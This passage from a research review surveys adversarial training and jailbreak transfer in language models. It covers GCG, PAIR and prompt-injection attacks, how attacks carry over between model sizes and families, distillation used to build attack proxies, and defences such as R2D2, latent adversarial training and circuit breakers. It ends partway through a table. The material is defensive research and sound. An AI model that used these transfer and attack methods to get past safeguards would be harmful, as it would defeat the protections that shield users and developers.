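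When the string was at the very beginning of the text, no model of any size was reliably protected, though Howe and colleagues ran this test only once because it takes much more compute. They suggest that larger models generalise further from the attacks they have seen, up to some limit. Another possible explanation is that the models mostly learned to ignore odd text near the end of the input, and larger models ignore it somewhat further from the end.

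After training against RandomToken, a weak attack, small models became noticeably more resistant to GCG, with the ASR falling from above 95% to below 75%, while larger models gained less. Howe and colleagues suspect that small models, which GCG almost always fools, can improve by learning something simple, such as to treat unexpected strings as suspicious, while larger models need training on more sophisticated attacks. In the preliminary report, however, protection carried over from RandomToken to GCG only in models above roughly 100 million parameters.

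The training schedule may explain the reversal. In the later experiment, the smallest model had 250 rounds of RandomToken training and the largest had five. The later tests also used a much longer GCG search. It is therefore unclear which sizes gain more from weak-attack training when they get the same number of examples. The gain was limited at every size. In Canale's analysis, RandomToken training never brought GCG's success rate down to 10%, and the lowest rates were between 15 and 35%.

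### When attacker and defender both spend more

The two sides' budgets come together in one graph. The horizontal axis shows D, the compute the defender has spent on adversarial training, and the vertical axis shows A, the compute an attacker needs per input to reach an ASR of 2%. Both axes are logarithmic, and each model size has its own line. A straight line on such a graph corresponds to

$$A = c(N)\, D^{\,s}$$

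where s is the slope and c(N) sets the height of the line for a model with N parameters. If s were 1, doubling the training budget would double the attacker's bill. Howe and colleagues found slopes below 1 at every size.

If s is 0.6, a value invented for illustration, an attacker needs 2^0.6, or about 1.5, times as much compute to stay at 2% when the defender doubles D. An attacker who has also doubled their compute has about a third more than they need, so the ASR rises. This surplus grows with each doubling. After ten, both sides use 1,024 times as much compute as they did at first, but the attacker needs only 64 times as much to stay at 2%, so they have 16 times what they need. Slopes were lower still when the attacker used a method or position that the training hadn't covered.

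On a model of fixed size, the defender loses ground if both sides keep doubling their compute. But Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could win in the long run, because the lines were higher for larger models. If that trend continued, a large enough adversarially trained model would take more compute to attack than to defend.

Their hope depends on c(N) and can come true without any change in s. But each move to a larger model gives only a one-time advantage. If the larger model's line is four times as high and s = 0.6, five more doublings on both sides erase that advantage, because the attacker's relative gain is 2^(5 × 0.4) = 4. To stay ahead, the defender has to keep moving to larger models, and the line has to rise with each move.

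If c(N) grows as N^γ, and the defender increases model size and training compute by the same factor each time, the compute an attacker needs grows as that factor to the power s + γ. It grows faster than the defender's training compute only if s + γ is above 1, so with s = 0.6, γ has to exceed 0.4.

Larger models get exactly that 0.4 without being any more robust, simply because they take more compute to run. Suppose that a given number of training rounds always forces the attacker to take the same number of search steps, whatever the size of the model. Each round and each step costs an amount proportional to N, so

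$$\frac{A}{N} \propto \left(\frac{D}{N}\right)^{s} \quad\Rightarrow\quad A \propto N^{1-s} D^{\,s}$$

The compute needed to attack a model grows with the model's size, but only as fast as the compute needed to defend it. The defender gains an advantage only if attacks on larger models also take more steps after the same number of rounds of adversarial training.

The evidence that larger models are harder to fool comes mainly from the Pythia family. Before adversarial training, GCG consistently needed more steps to fool larger Pythia models, but about the same number for Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. After training, the larger Pythia models were still harder to fool with a longer GCG search, and size again made less difference for Qwen2.5. Qwen2.5 is probably the better guide to current systems because it is more modern and was pretrained on far more text. But the comparison isn't decisive,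 because Howe and colleagues adversarially trained a much narrower range of Qwen2.5 sizes.

All three attacks add strings to the input. As models grow, their vulnerability to such strings and to fluent jailbreaks can change in opposite directions, so the graph may be a poor guide to how they handle attackers who reword the request. A chat model can also give a harmful answer in many ways, while a spam filter has only one wrong label to avoid.

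The data are weakest for the largest model, which matters most for any extrapolation. It had only five rounds of training, and a bug in the code led to an underestimate of the compute used to attack it. Howe and colleagues corrected one of their graphs by assuming that an attack of a given length takes the same share of pretraining compute at every model size. The assumption is sound for Pythia because every size saw the same amount of text, but it means they inferred the largest model's position on that graph from the smaller models. At 11.6 billion parameters, the largest model is also far smaller than frontier models.

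The graph doesn't show how a more efficient defence could help the defender. Howe and colleagues note that latent adversarial training, which perturbs a model's internal vectors, takes less compute than GCG and might improve the slopes.

Training on shorter attacks is another way to save compute. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* that a model can learn to resist added strings of length M by training on strings whose length grows only as √M. If the attack strings become four times as long, the training strings only have to become twice as long. When they trained five open language models on GCG strings of 20 tokens, the success rate of attacks using strings of up to 120 tokens fell by at least 30% in every experiment.

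This scaling relation favours the defender, but it is about string length, while the graph measures compute. A GCG attacker can use more compute by searching for longer, without adding tokens. The mathematical proof covers a one-layer model without the usual nonlinear steps, learning simple regression problems, so for real language models the square-root rule is supported only by the experiments.

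### Models that write answers

Several later studies adversarially trained chat models, but many can't show an effect of size. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained an attacking model and a defending model against each other. Their two defenders were close in size, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. Hu and colleagues used a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 14 billion, so the models differed in both size and family.

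*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) offers a cleaner comparison. It applies a method called Self-RedTeam to Qwen2.5 chat models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The same model plays an attacker, which rewrites a request to hide its intent, and a defender, which answers the rewritten request without seeing the attacker's reasoning. A separate 7-billion-parameter model then classifies the exchange, and the two roles receive opposite rewards for the outcome.

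Half of the starting requests are harmless. The attacker makes these look suspicious and wins if the defender refuses, so refusing everything is a losing strategy. Liu and colleagues also train the model on ordinary helpful answers to maintain its conversational quality.

The table gives the ASR before and after training, with the relative reduction in brackets. The first two rows are collections of stored jailbreaks. The other three are adaptive attacks: PAIR, AutoDAN, and X-Teaming, which plans an attack over several messages.

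| Test | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 36.5% → 24.5% (33%) | 30.3% → 17.9% (41%) | 16.9% → 8.0% (53%) |
| WildJailbreak | 86.6% → 53.9% (38%) | 86.4% → 48.9% (43%) | 74.2% → 37.2% (50%) |
| PAIR | 29.7% → 14.8% (50%) | 30.5% → 18.5% (39%) | 21.8% → 10.8% (51%) |
| AutoDAN | 51.8% → 45.2% (13%) | 55.5% → 33.6% (39%) | 17.0% → 10.5% (38%) |
| X-Teaming | 88% → 62% (30%) | 88% → 80% (9%) | 76% → 66% (13%) |

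Whether adversarial training appears to work better on larger models depends on the measure. On the stored jailbreaks, the relative reduction grew steadily with size. Liu and colleagues report average relative improvements of 33.4%, 39.5% and 44.7%, from the smallest model to the largest, across nine tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests. In percentage points, however, the WildGuardTest results improved by 12.0, 12.4 and 8.9, so the largest model gained least.

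The adaptive attacks show no steady trend with model size, even in relative terms. PAIR's success rate halved for the smallest and largest models and fell less for the middle one. X-Teaming's success rate fell most against the smallest model and was still 66% against the largest. These attacks test robustness better than the stored jailbreaks do. Their judges also differed from the one that rewarded the models during training, which graded some of the stored jailbreaks.

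Here too, the larger model started out safer. On WildGuardTest, the 14-billion-parameter model had a lower attack success rate before Self-RedTeam than the 3-billion-parameter model had after it. Any increase in over-refusal was small and didn't noticeably depend on model size. On one test of harmless requests that sound dangerous, all three models became slightly more willing to answer.

*MixAT* extends the comparison to Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. Its training method, also called MixAT, rewords harmful requests and then shifts the token vectors of the reworded text. The paper also tests each step alone, using the method of Xhonneux and colleagues as the vector-only recipe. It measures robustness by the share of 40 harmful requests that the model complies with at least once when the attacker tries the plain request and six kinds of jailbreak. It tests over-refusal with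 250 harmless requests, many of which resemble harmful ones.

| Training | Some attack worked: 14 billion | 32 billion | Harmless requests answered: 14 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 99.2% | 98.8% |
| Rewordings only | 85% | 100% | 71.6% | 92.0% |
| Vector shifts only | 92.5% | 82.5% | 52.4% | 42.0% |
| Both (MixAT) | 15% | 7.5% | 40.4% | 47.2% |

The full method did slightly better on the larger model, but the difference between 15% and 7.5% is three requests out of 40. Both models also refused more than half of the harmless requests, so much of their robustness came from refusing anything that looked suspicious. The MixAT runs cost about $30 for the smaller model and $53 for the larger. Both models trained for 300 steps, so the experiment can't show whether the larger one would have needed fewer.

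Training on rewordings alone cut the success rate of human-written jailbreaks from 100% to 2.5% on the 14-billion-parameter model. On the 32-billion-parameter model, these jailbreaks still worked every time, and AutoDAN's success rate rose from 17.5% to 55%. The larger model also still answered most harmless requests, which suggests that it learned little from the training. Larger models might need more steps of this kind of training, which would be the opposite of what Howe and colleagues found for classifiers. But a failed training run is an equally plausible explanation, since only one such model was reported at each size.

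## When do attacks found on one model work on another?

If models of different sizes share weaknesses, a developer can find attacks on a small model with less compute and use them to train and test a large one. If they don't, the developer has to attack the large model directly, and a small model's robustness is little evidence of the large one's. Shared weaknesses would also help attackers who can't get a closed model's weights, because they could develop attacks on another model.

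### Transfer to frontier models since 2023

Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced GCG in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), which made transfer a central concern. They optimised attack strings on Vicuna and Guanaco, two sets of open models, and used them unchanged on closed ones. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) reports that these attacks worked more than 45% of the time on GPT-4 and Claude 1, and more than 85% on GPT-3.5.

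GCG strings now rarely work on another developer's frontier model. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) used GCG to write prompt injections against Qwen3-4B acting as an agent that handled tasks like email and bank payments. They optimised some injections for a single task and others for many tasks at once, then tried them on seven other models, using only tasks where the attack had worked on Qwen3-4B. A program, rather than a language model, checked whether the agent had carried out the attacker's instruction.

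| Model under attack | Injections made for one task | Injections made for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

Within the Qwen3 family, the injections kept between a third and three-quarters of their success, even on models with nearly 60 times as many parameters. The two largest models also have a different architecture, in which only part of the network runs for each token. Moving to another developer's model made far more difference than changing size and architecture within the family.

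The low rates on GPT-5 are partly due to its general robustness. Hofer and colleagues also attacked it directly with TAP, a black-box attack that extends PAIR, and fewer than 5% of attempts succeeded. But over four separate searches, the version of TAP designed for many tasks succeeded at least once on 30% of the tasks. As in Google's tests of Gemini 2.5, reused attacks made the model look safer than a new search did.

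Other kinds of attack still transfer between developers' models. In *JailBound* (2026), text attacks optimised on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeded 20.8% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They worked better on several open models, though filters around Claude may explain some of the difference. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) reports that simulated conversations developed against an open model had high success rates on closed frontier models from other families. It also reports that attacks developed on larger open models transferred better.

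Jailbreaks selected using a small model can work on a larger model from the same family. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) used a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model to learn which jailbreaks to choose, and those choices succeeded about 82% of the time on the 27-billion-parameter version.

Skill at writing attacks can transfer too. *DACE* (2026) trained an attacking model against open models, then used it inside four automated attack methods against GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The trained attacker did better than the untrained one in all eight combinations of method and target. At least one of these methods queries the target during its search, so the result doesn't show that finished prompts would transfer.

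### Strong attacks and similar models

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) looked for a way to predict when a jailbreak will transfer. They gave 10,329 jailbreak prompts to 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, ranging from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, and collected ten answers to each prompt. A judge scored every answer from 0 to 1 for how much it would help someone with the harmful aim.

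A prompt's strength on the source model is its average score over ten answers. This separates a prompt that worked once by chance from one that works nearly every time. A prompt counts as successful on the target model if at least one of its ten answers there scores 0.5 or higher.

The other factor is how similarly the two models represent text. Each layer of a model turns a prompt into vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Angell and colleagues compare models by checking which prompts have similar vectors in each one. Researchers can't usually compare the vectors number by number between models, because the lists may differ in length and the same position may mean something different.

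Take four prompts: a request for a bread recipe, one for a soup recipe, one for a poem about bread and one for a poem about the sea. In model A, the two recipes are each other's nearest neighbours, and so are the two poems. Model B agrees except that the nearest neighbour of the bread poem is the bread recipe. If G is the set of links from each prompt to its nearest neighbour, each model has four links. The models share three of them, and there are five different links in total, so

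$$\text{similarity} = \frac{|G_A \cap G_B|}{|G_A \cup G_B|} = \frac{3}{5} = 0.6$$

The measurement used 10,000 harmless instructions and the 100 nearest neighbours of each. Because the instructions are harmless, the result shouldn't depend on what each model refuses.

For every pair of models, the researchers then calculated how well a prompt's strength on one model (the source) predicted its success on the other (the target). They measured this as the chance that a prompt that succeeded on the target had been stronger on the source than a prompt that failed. Strength was always a good predictor when the two models were very similar. Results varied widely among less similar pairs, some of which still showed strong transfer. The relationship between similarity and transfer was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

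These comparisons don't establish that similar representations cause transfer, because models from one family also tend to have similar safety training. Angell and colleagues therefore made a source model more like its target by distillation, which means training one model to imitate another's answers. They trained the source on the target's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, and mixed in the source's own refusals so that it would keep refusing harmful requests. The training data contained none of the target's answers to harmful requests.

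They did this with three pairs of models from different families. The largest change came from training Qwen2.5-14B on answers from Gemma-2-27B, which raised the similarity between the two models from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong on the source became more successful on the target, including both the stored prompts and new GCG strings made on the distilled model. The early success against GPT-3.5 fits this finding, because Vicuna was trained on conversations with ChatGPT.

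Distillation gives better evidence of a causal link than comparing existing models does. But it changes more than the similarity score, and extra training might make attacks from any source model more general. Training the source model on a third model's answers would help rule that out. An attacker may need only a closed model's answers to ordinary questions to build a better stand-in for it. Angell and colleagues recommend that developers add separate classifiers to check prompts or answers, since safety training alone can't prevent this.

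### What makes a string strong

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, studied what successful GCG strings do inside a model. They used four open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. For each model, they made 100 strings for each of 100 harmful requests, then added every string to the other 99 requests, which gave 990,000 combinations.

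In their main measurements, Ball and colleagues tested how far each attack string pushed a request away from refusal along the model's refusal direction. This direction is the difference between the model's average internal vector for harmful prompts and its average for harmless ones. Adding it to the model's internal vectors can make the model refuse a harmless request, and subtracting it can make the model comply with a harmful one.

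A stronger push predicted success in all four models. When push strength was considered alone, an increase of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by between 3.6 and 35, depending on the model. Similarity in meaning between the new request and the original one mattered much less. So a string that works on many requests seems to work mainly by suppressing refusal, and less by suiting a particular topic.

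To test whether the push helps, the researchers changed GCG's search to favour strings with a stronger push. At the best setting, success on one of the models rose from 1.4% to 2.1%. Weighting the push too heavily made the attack worse than unmodified GCG.

The evidence about transfer between models is much more limited because it comes from one pair. Strings made on Llama-3.2-1B transferred to Qwen2.5-3B better than strings made on Qwen transferred to Llama. A stronger push again predicted success on Qwen, but too few strings worked on Llama to show how they differed from those that failed.

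Ball and colleagues describe this as better transfer from a more aligned model to a less aligned one. However, Qwen was also the easiest of the four models to attack with strings found on the model itself, so the difference may come from Qwen as the target. Even if strings found on well-defended models are stronger, attackers will find fewer of them. For example, in *AnchorRep* (2026), which proposes a defence against transferred attacks, GCG succeeded on 5% of requests against Llama-3-8B, compared with 77% against a Mistral model.

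### Changing the text or changing the vectors

All the attacks so far change the text that a model reads. An attacker with full access can also change the vectors inside the model. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues argue in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) that attacks on inputs can transfer, but attacks on internal vectors generally can't unless the two models' vectors are geometrically aligned.

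Their argument uses two simple models that give the same output for every input. The first turns an input x into a vector φ(x) and computes its output as w · φ(x), where w is a fixed set of weights. The second transforms all the vectors by an invertible matrix and adjusts its weights to compensate:

$$\tilde\phi(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x), \qquad \tilde w = Q^{T}w$$

An attack that changes x works equally well on both models, because they give the same output for every x. If the attacker instead adds δ to the internal vector, the first model's output changes by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ. If Q is a quarter turn in two dimensions and δ points in the same direction as w, the attack has its full effect on the first model and none on the second.

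With many dimensions, a random rotation is almost as bad for the attacker as a quarter turn. The attack's typical effect on the second model is about 1/√H of its effect on the first, where H is the number of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, that is 1/64, or less than 2%. The effect is also as likely to push the output away from the attacker's goal as toward it.

A rotation leaves the distances between vectors unchanged, so these two models would count as identical under the similarity measure Angell and colleagues used. Two models can therefore group prompts in the same way, which seems to help text attacks transfer, even if an internal attack on one has no effect on the other.

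Gupta and colleagues tested the idea on ten image classifiers with the same architecture and training data but different random starting points. Changes to the picture transferred with little or no loss, while changes to the vectors transferred much less. Vector changes made in the first layer sometimes transferred, perhaps because the classifiers had not yet diverged much by that layer.

They then tested eight language models, in groups whose vectors had the same length. For each model, they optimised a set of vectors to insert before the user's request, and these almost never jailbroke the other models in the group. This result is less certain because the attack's success also varied a lot between runs on the model it was optimised for. But the same kind of attack did transfer between 13 versions of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, fine-tuned on different data or for different lengths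 of time. The vectors of these versions still pointed in nearly the same directions, with a cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for unrelated models.

This matters for adversarial training because Xhonneux and colleagues train models against shifts in token vectors. Shifts generated on a small model would probably be useless on a model from another family, so a developer would have to generate new ones.

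The same argument may explain an odd result with vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text. Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) optimised images that jailbroke the models they were made on but had almost no effect on others, even when they optimised an image on eight models at once. In many such models, an adapter converts the picture into vectors for the language model. Gupta and colleagues suggest that each model's adapter does this differently, so changing the picture is more like changing the model's internal vectors than changing its text. Text attacks on these models did transfer. Strings made on two of them succeeded between 0 and 100% of the time on 14 others, with some sign of better transfer between models built on the same language model.

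In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) developed a jailbreak image against a 7-billion-parameter model. The image raised the attack success rate on GPT-5 only from 24% to 26%, and lowered it on Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 30% to 20%.

### Using a small model to screen prompts

Transfer can also help a defender detect attacks. Cai and colleagues made attacks on three large open models, with 14 to 72 billion parameters, and tried them on six small ones, with 125 million to 1 billion. For some pairs of large and small models, as many as 88% of GCG prompts worked on both. For AutoDAN, the highest rate was 53%, and most pairs were below 20%. Attacks that usually failed on a small model still often produced at least a few unsafe answers out of 20, while harmless prompts almost never did.

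They used this difference to screen prompts. Before a prompt reaches the large model, a small draft model writes 20 short answers to it, and a separate safety classifier checks them. If the classifier flags more than 15% of the answers, the system refuses the request. Refusals by the draft model also count as warning signs.

The screen reduced the share of attacks that got through by an average of 32% compared with the same classifier reading only the prompt. Most of this came from GCG, where the reduction was 57%, compared with about 8% for AutoDAN. The screen took at most 1.4 seconds, while waiting for the large model's full answer and then checking it could take more than five minutes. The screen let through 98% of harmless prompts, the same as the prompt-only classifier. The harmless prompts were everyday requests for help with writing or reasoning, so they aren't a demanding test of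 over-refusal.

The screen may work even if the two models share no weakness. One of the draft models, OPT-125M, has only been pretrained, so it has no refusals for a jailbreak to disable. An unsafe draft may make a disguised request easier for the classifier to recognise.

This could also explain why the screen helps so little against AutoDAN. If the draft model can't follow an elaborate disguise, its answers may contain nothing for the classifier to flag. Cai and colleagues argue that differences in vocabulary make it hard to design a prompt that fools both models, but an attacker might not need to fool the draft model if the prompt is too complicated for it to follow.

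### Shared features or shared gaps?

Researchers explain transfer in two ways. One is that models learn similar features because they train on much the same text, so when one model fails to detect a prompt's harmful purpose, another does too. The other is that different developers' safety training has the same gaps. If no developer trains its models to refuse harmful requests in a rare language, every model may answer them, even if the models represent text differently.

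The distillation experiment favours shared features as the explanation, because the source became a better stand-in for the target without seeing how the target responds to harmful requests. *One Leak Away* (2025) seems to support this explanation too. It used a model's internal vectors to predict whether a jailbreak would also work on a fine-tuned version that the predictor had not seen, and was right at least about 75% of the time. But the starting model was Llama 2 7B Chat, which already had safety training, so its fine-tuned versions could have inherited the gaps in that training as well as the model's features.

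Some results are better explained by shared gaps in safety training. *SoK* (2026), a survey with its own tests, found that several attacks, including PAIR, were more successful on average against the target model than against the source model. An attack that relied on quirks of its source should become weaker elsewhere, so these targets were probably less well defended. The survey combines the two explanations, attributing transfer to regions of the models' representations that none of their safety training covered.

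In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) make the most direct attempt to hold safety training fixed. They took 75 pretrained models with 1 billion parameters each, from three separate runs on each of 25 pretraining datasets. They gave two copies of each model the same safety training, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models. They then sampled 20 answers from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and measured how often it failed to refuse.

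| What two models share, besides safety training | Correlation between the prompts that break them | Chance that a prompt that reliably breaks one also reliably breaks the other |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| The same pretraining data, but separate runs | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither the run nor the data | 0.779 | 58.7% |

Two models with the same pretraining data and safety training had noticeably different weaknesses if they came from separate pretraining runs. This suggests that gaps in the safety data alone don't decide which jailbreaks work, since all three rows would then be about the same. Changing the data as well as the run made little further difference. Even repeating a run with the same starting weights and data order raised the correlation only to 0.844, because tiny differences in how the hardware carries out the calculations still lead to a different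 model. The effect of a new run was about the same size when Chang and colleagues replaced the safety data with other public data.

Shared features in the broad sense don't fully explain this either, since models trained on the same text should learn much the same features. Some weaknesses seem to be accidents of a single run. But the correlation of 0.779 between models with different pretraining data is still high. It could come from gaps in their shared safety training, from features that models learn from any large body of text, or from some prompts being stronger jailbreaks for any model, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

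The main judge also missed many refusals. It counted models as failing to refuse 53% of the time, but a check against human labels lowered this to 28%. The effect of separate runs still appeared in the human labels for the four models where Chang and colleagues made this comparison.

A group of the strongest prompts is more reliable to reuse than any single prompt. The top 10% of prompts on one model worked 93% as often on a model from another run on the same data. But the best of 91 jailbreak templates on one model was also the best on the other in only 27% of pairs. Since even models with the same size, architecture and safety training differed this much, a frontier developer would need a large and varied set of attacks from the small model, and would also need to search the frontier model for weaknesses that the small one doesn't have.

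## Does a training recipe work on a different model family?

Two models with the same size and safety training can break on different jailbreaks, so a developer usually has to search each new model for its own weaknesses. The same procedure for finding and removing them may still work across models. Researchers published the best-known recipes in 2024 and tested them on a handful of open models with at most 8 billion parameters. When others reran some of these recipes, most still blocked stored attacks, but several worsened the models' answers to harmless requests. This happened even on some models that a recipe's creators had used.

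### R2D2 and its pool of attacks

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, introduced R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense) together with their benchmark. R2D2 trains a model against GCG, which took about 20 minutes to build a single attack on a 7-billion-parameter model. To save time, R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 attacks and goes on improving them as the model changes. Each training step goes like this:

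1. Draw eight attacks from the pool.
2. Improve each one with a few more steps of GCG search against the current model.
3. Update the model on these attacks and on ordinary conversations.

After every 50 steps, R2D2 also resets a fifth of the pool so that the attacks stay varied. For an attacked prompt x′, a fixed refusal r and the harmful text t that the attacker wants, the loss is

$$-\log p_\theta(r \mid x') - \log\left(1 - p_\theta(t \mid x')\right) + L_{\text{chat}}$$

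The first term makes the refusal more likely, the second makes the harmful text less likely, and the third is the usual loss on ordinary conversations.

A full run had 500 steps and updated attacks 4,000 times. Building 4,000 attacks from scratch would have taken more than 1,300 GPU hours, while the whole run took 128 GPU hours (16 hours on eight GPUs).

Mazeika and colleagues tested R2D2 on one model, the pretrained Mistral 7B, with the training code and conversation data from Zephyr 7B. GCG succeeded on 5.9% of test cases against the trained model, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat. The 5.9% rate was a record low in early 2024 for a model without outside filters, but attacks have improved since. R2D2 helped less against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR and TAP. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that training may need to include several kinds of attack.

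### Attacks on token vectors

The recipe of Xhonneux and colleagues replaces GCG with small shifts in the token vectors. The attack starts from the original vectors and repeatedly moves every number in them by a fixed amount α, in whichever direction makes the harmful answer more likely:

$$\delta_{k+1} = \delta_k + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_\delta \log p_\theta(y_{\text{harm}} \mid x + \delta_k)\right)$$

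A limit on the size of the shifts, set relative to the average length of the model's token vectors, keeps them small.

Xhonneux and colleagues use a loss similar to R2D2's, but the term that pushes the model away from the harmful answer is log p instead of −log(1 − p). R2D2's term fades out once the harmful answer is unlikely. Theirs keeps rewarding the model for making that answer even less likely, so they added a cutoff that almost switches the term off at a chosen value. When they tried R2D2's term with their own attacks, they couldn't find a model that was both robust and useful, so this part of R2D2 failed to carry over even to a closely related recipe.

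A second version, CAPO, needs no ordinary conversations. It compares the model with a frozen copy from before training, whose probabilities are p₀:

$$h = \log\frac{p_\theta(y_{\text{safe}} \mid x')}{p_0(y_{\text{safe}} \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y_{\text{harm}} \mid x')}{p_0(y_{\text{harm}} \mid x)}, \qquad \text{loss} = \left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

Here h measures how far training has moved the model from the harmful answer towards the safe one. The loss is lowest when h reaches a target set by β, and moving past that target raises the loss again. This discourages the model from learning to refuse everything.

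### Attacks deeper in the network

Latent adversarial training changes vectors further inside the model. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) proposed it to protect against failures that developers have no examples of. The hope was that many different inputs cause failures through similar internal states, so training on those states would cover inputs nobody had thought of. The paper also reports cases where training for robustness made a model more vulnerable to new kinds of failure.

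The attack in that paper looked for any internal change that made the right answer less likely. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, aimed it at a particular harmful answer instead. If f is the part of the model that turns a prompt into internal vectors and g is the part that turns those vectors into an answer, the attacker and the trainer solve

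$$\delta^{*} = \arg\min_{\delta} L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\, y_{\text{harm}}\big), \qquad \min_\theta L\big(g(f(x)+\delta^{*}),\, y_{\text{safe}}\big)$$

The attack changes four evenly spaced layers at once. Sheshadri and colleagues combined it with attacks on token vectors and tested the combination on Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B. They also reran R2D2 on Llama 2. The new recipe did at least as well as R2D2 on all but one measure, with over 700 times fewer passes through the model.

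The Llama 3 results also include refusal training without any attacks. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer.

| Test on Llama 3 8B | Original model | Refusal training only | With vector attacks added |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |

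Refusal training alone accounted for most of the improvement against GCG and prefilling, so a study without this comparison would overestimate how much the attacks helped. But refusal training alone made the model more vulnerable to PAIR, and only the version trained with attacks resisted PAIR better than the original model. Sheshadri and colleagues still found jailbreaks for the trained model by hand.

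Sheshadri and colleagues used a slightly different recipe for each model. On Llama 2, they mixed in ordinary conversations to keep the model helpful. On Llama 3, they penalised changes in the model's predictions on harmless prompts, because this generally worked better. Even so, Llama 3 scored higher on all three of their measures of general performance with refusal training alone.

A later recipe, LATPC, avoids searching for the internal attack. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models*, compare the model's vectors for harmful and harmless queries. The average difference D at a layer is roughly what distinguishes a request the model will refuse. They keep only the positions where this difference varies least from one pair of queries to the next, marked by a mask M of ones and zeros. During training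 they subtract the result from the vector H of each harmful query,

$$\hat{H} = H - \lambda\, M \odot D$$

and train the model to refuse anyway. The number λ sets the strength of the attack, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors position by position. The subtraction imitates jailbreaks that make a harmful request look harmless inside the model. Since D comes from the model itself, a developer can calculate it for a new family without a costly search.

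To limit over-refusal, LATPC adds a correction when the model is in use. A simple classifier flags harmless queries that resemble harmful ones, and the system shifts their vectors towards those of plainly harmless queries. Yi and colleagues tested LATPC against five kinds of jailbreak that disguise the request, and report that it balanced safety and usefulness better than earlier defences. A harder test would be an attacker who can search for prompts that defeat the finished system, including the correction.

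### Circuit breakers

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) introduced circuit breakers, which also change how a model represents harmful text. They aren't adversarial training in the strict sense, because nobody attacks the model during training. The method needs examples of harmful content, but no inputs built to make the model fail.

Training compares the model's internal vectors h with the vectors h₀ of a frozen copy of the original. Leaving out the weights on the two terms, the loss is

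$$\max\big(0,\ \cos(h_0(x_{\text{harm}}),\, h(x_{\text{harm}}))\big) + \lVert h_0(x_{\text{ok}}) - h(x_{\text{ok}}) \rVert$$

The first term turns the vectors for harmful text until they are at right angles to their old direction. The second keeps the vectors for acceptable text, including refusals, where they were. If a jailbreak gets the model to begin a harmful answer, the changed vectors should stop the model from continuing coherently. In principle this works against any jailbreak, since the harmful content is much the same whichever prompt produced it.

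The original evaluation of circuit breakers included an attacker who could change the vectors of the input tokens by any amount. It reported attack success rates (ASR) of only 15.7% on a protected Mistral 7B and 9.6% on a protected Llama 3 8B. Schwinn and Geisler (2024) found these numbers suspicious because such unlimited attacks normally succeed every time. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, they improved the attack's search and starting point, which raised the ASR above 50% on both models. When they also checked 20 answers per request instead of one, the ASR was 100% on both.

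False positives from the automatic judge are unlikely to explain this. Schwinn and Geisler checked 20 of the successful answers by hand for each model and found one error, on a request for which other answers were clear successes. The same attack reached 100% on three models without circuit breakers, so the result shows that the original test was too weak, not that circuit breakers make a model more vulnerable. The attack requires access to the model's weights, so it matters mainly for open models.

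### What happened when others retrained the models

*AnchorRep* reports the broadest rerun of these methods. It used the published code to retrain circuit breakers and three related methods, RMU, RepBend and CRL, on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. RMU was designed to make models forget dangerous knowledge, while RepBend and CRL change a model's internal vectors to prevent harmful answers.

The test used GCG prompts made on 19 other models. The researchers also counted garbled answers to 1,320 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The last row shows their own method, also called AnchorRep.

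| Method | Llama 3: ASR | Llama 3: garbled answers | Mistral: ASR | Mistral: garbled answers |
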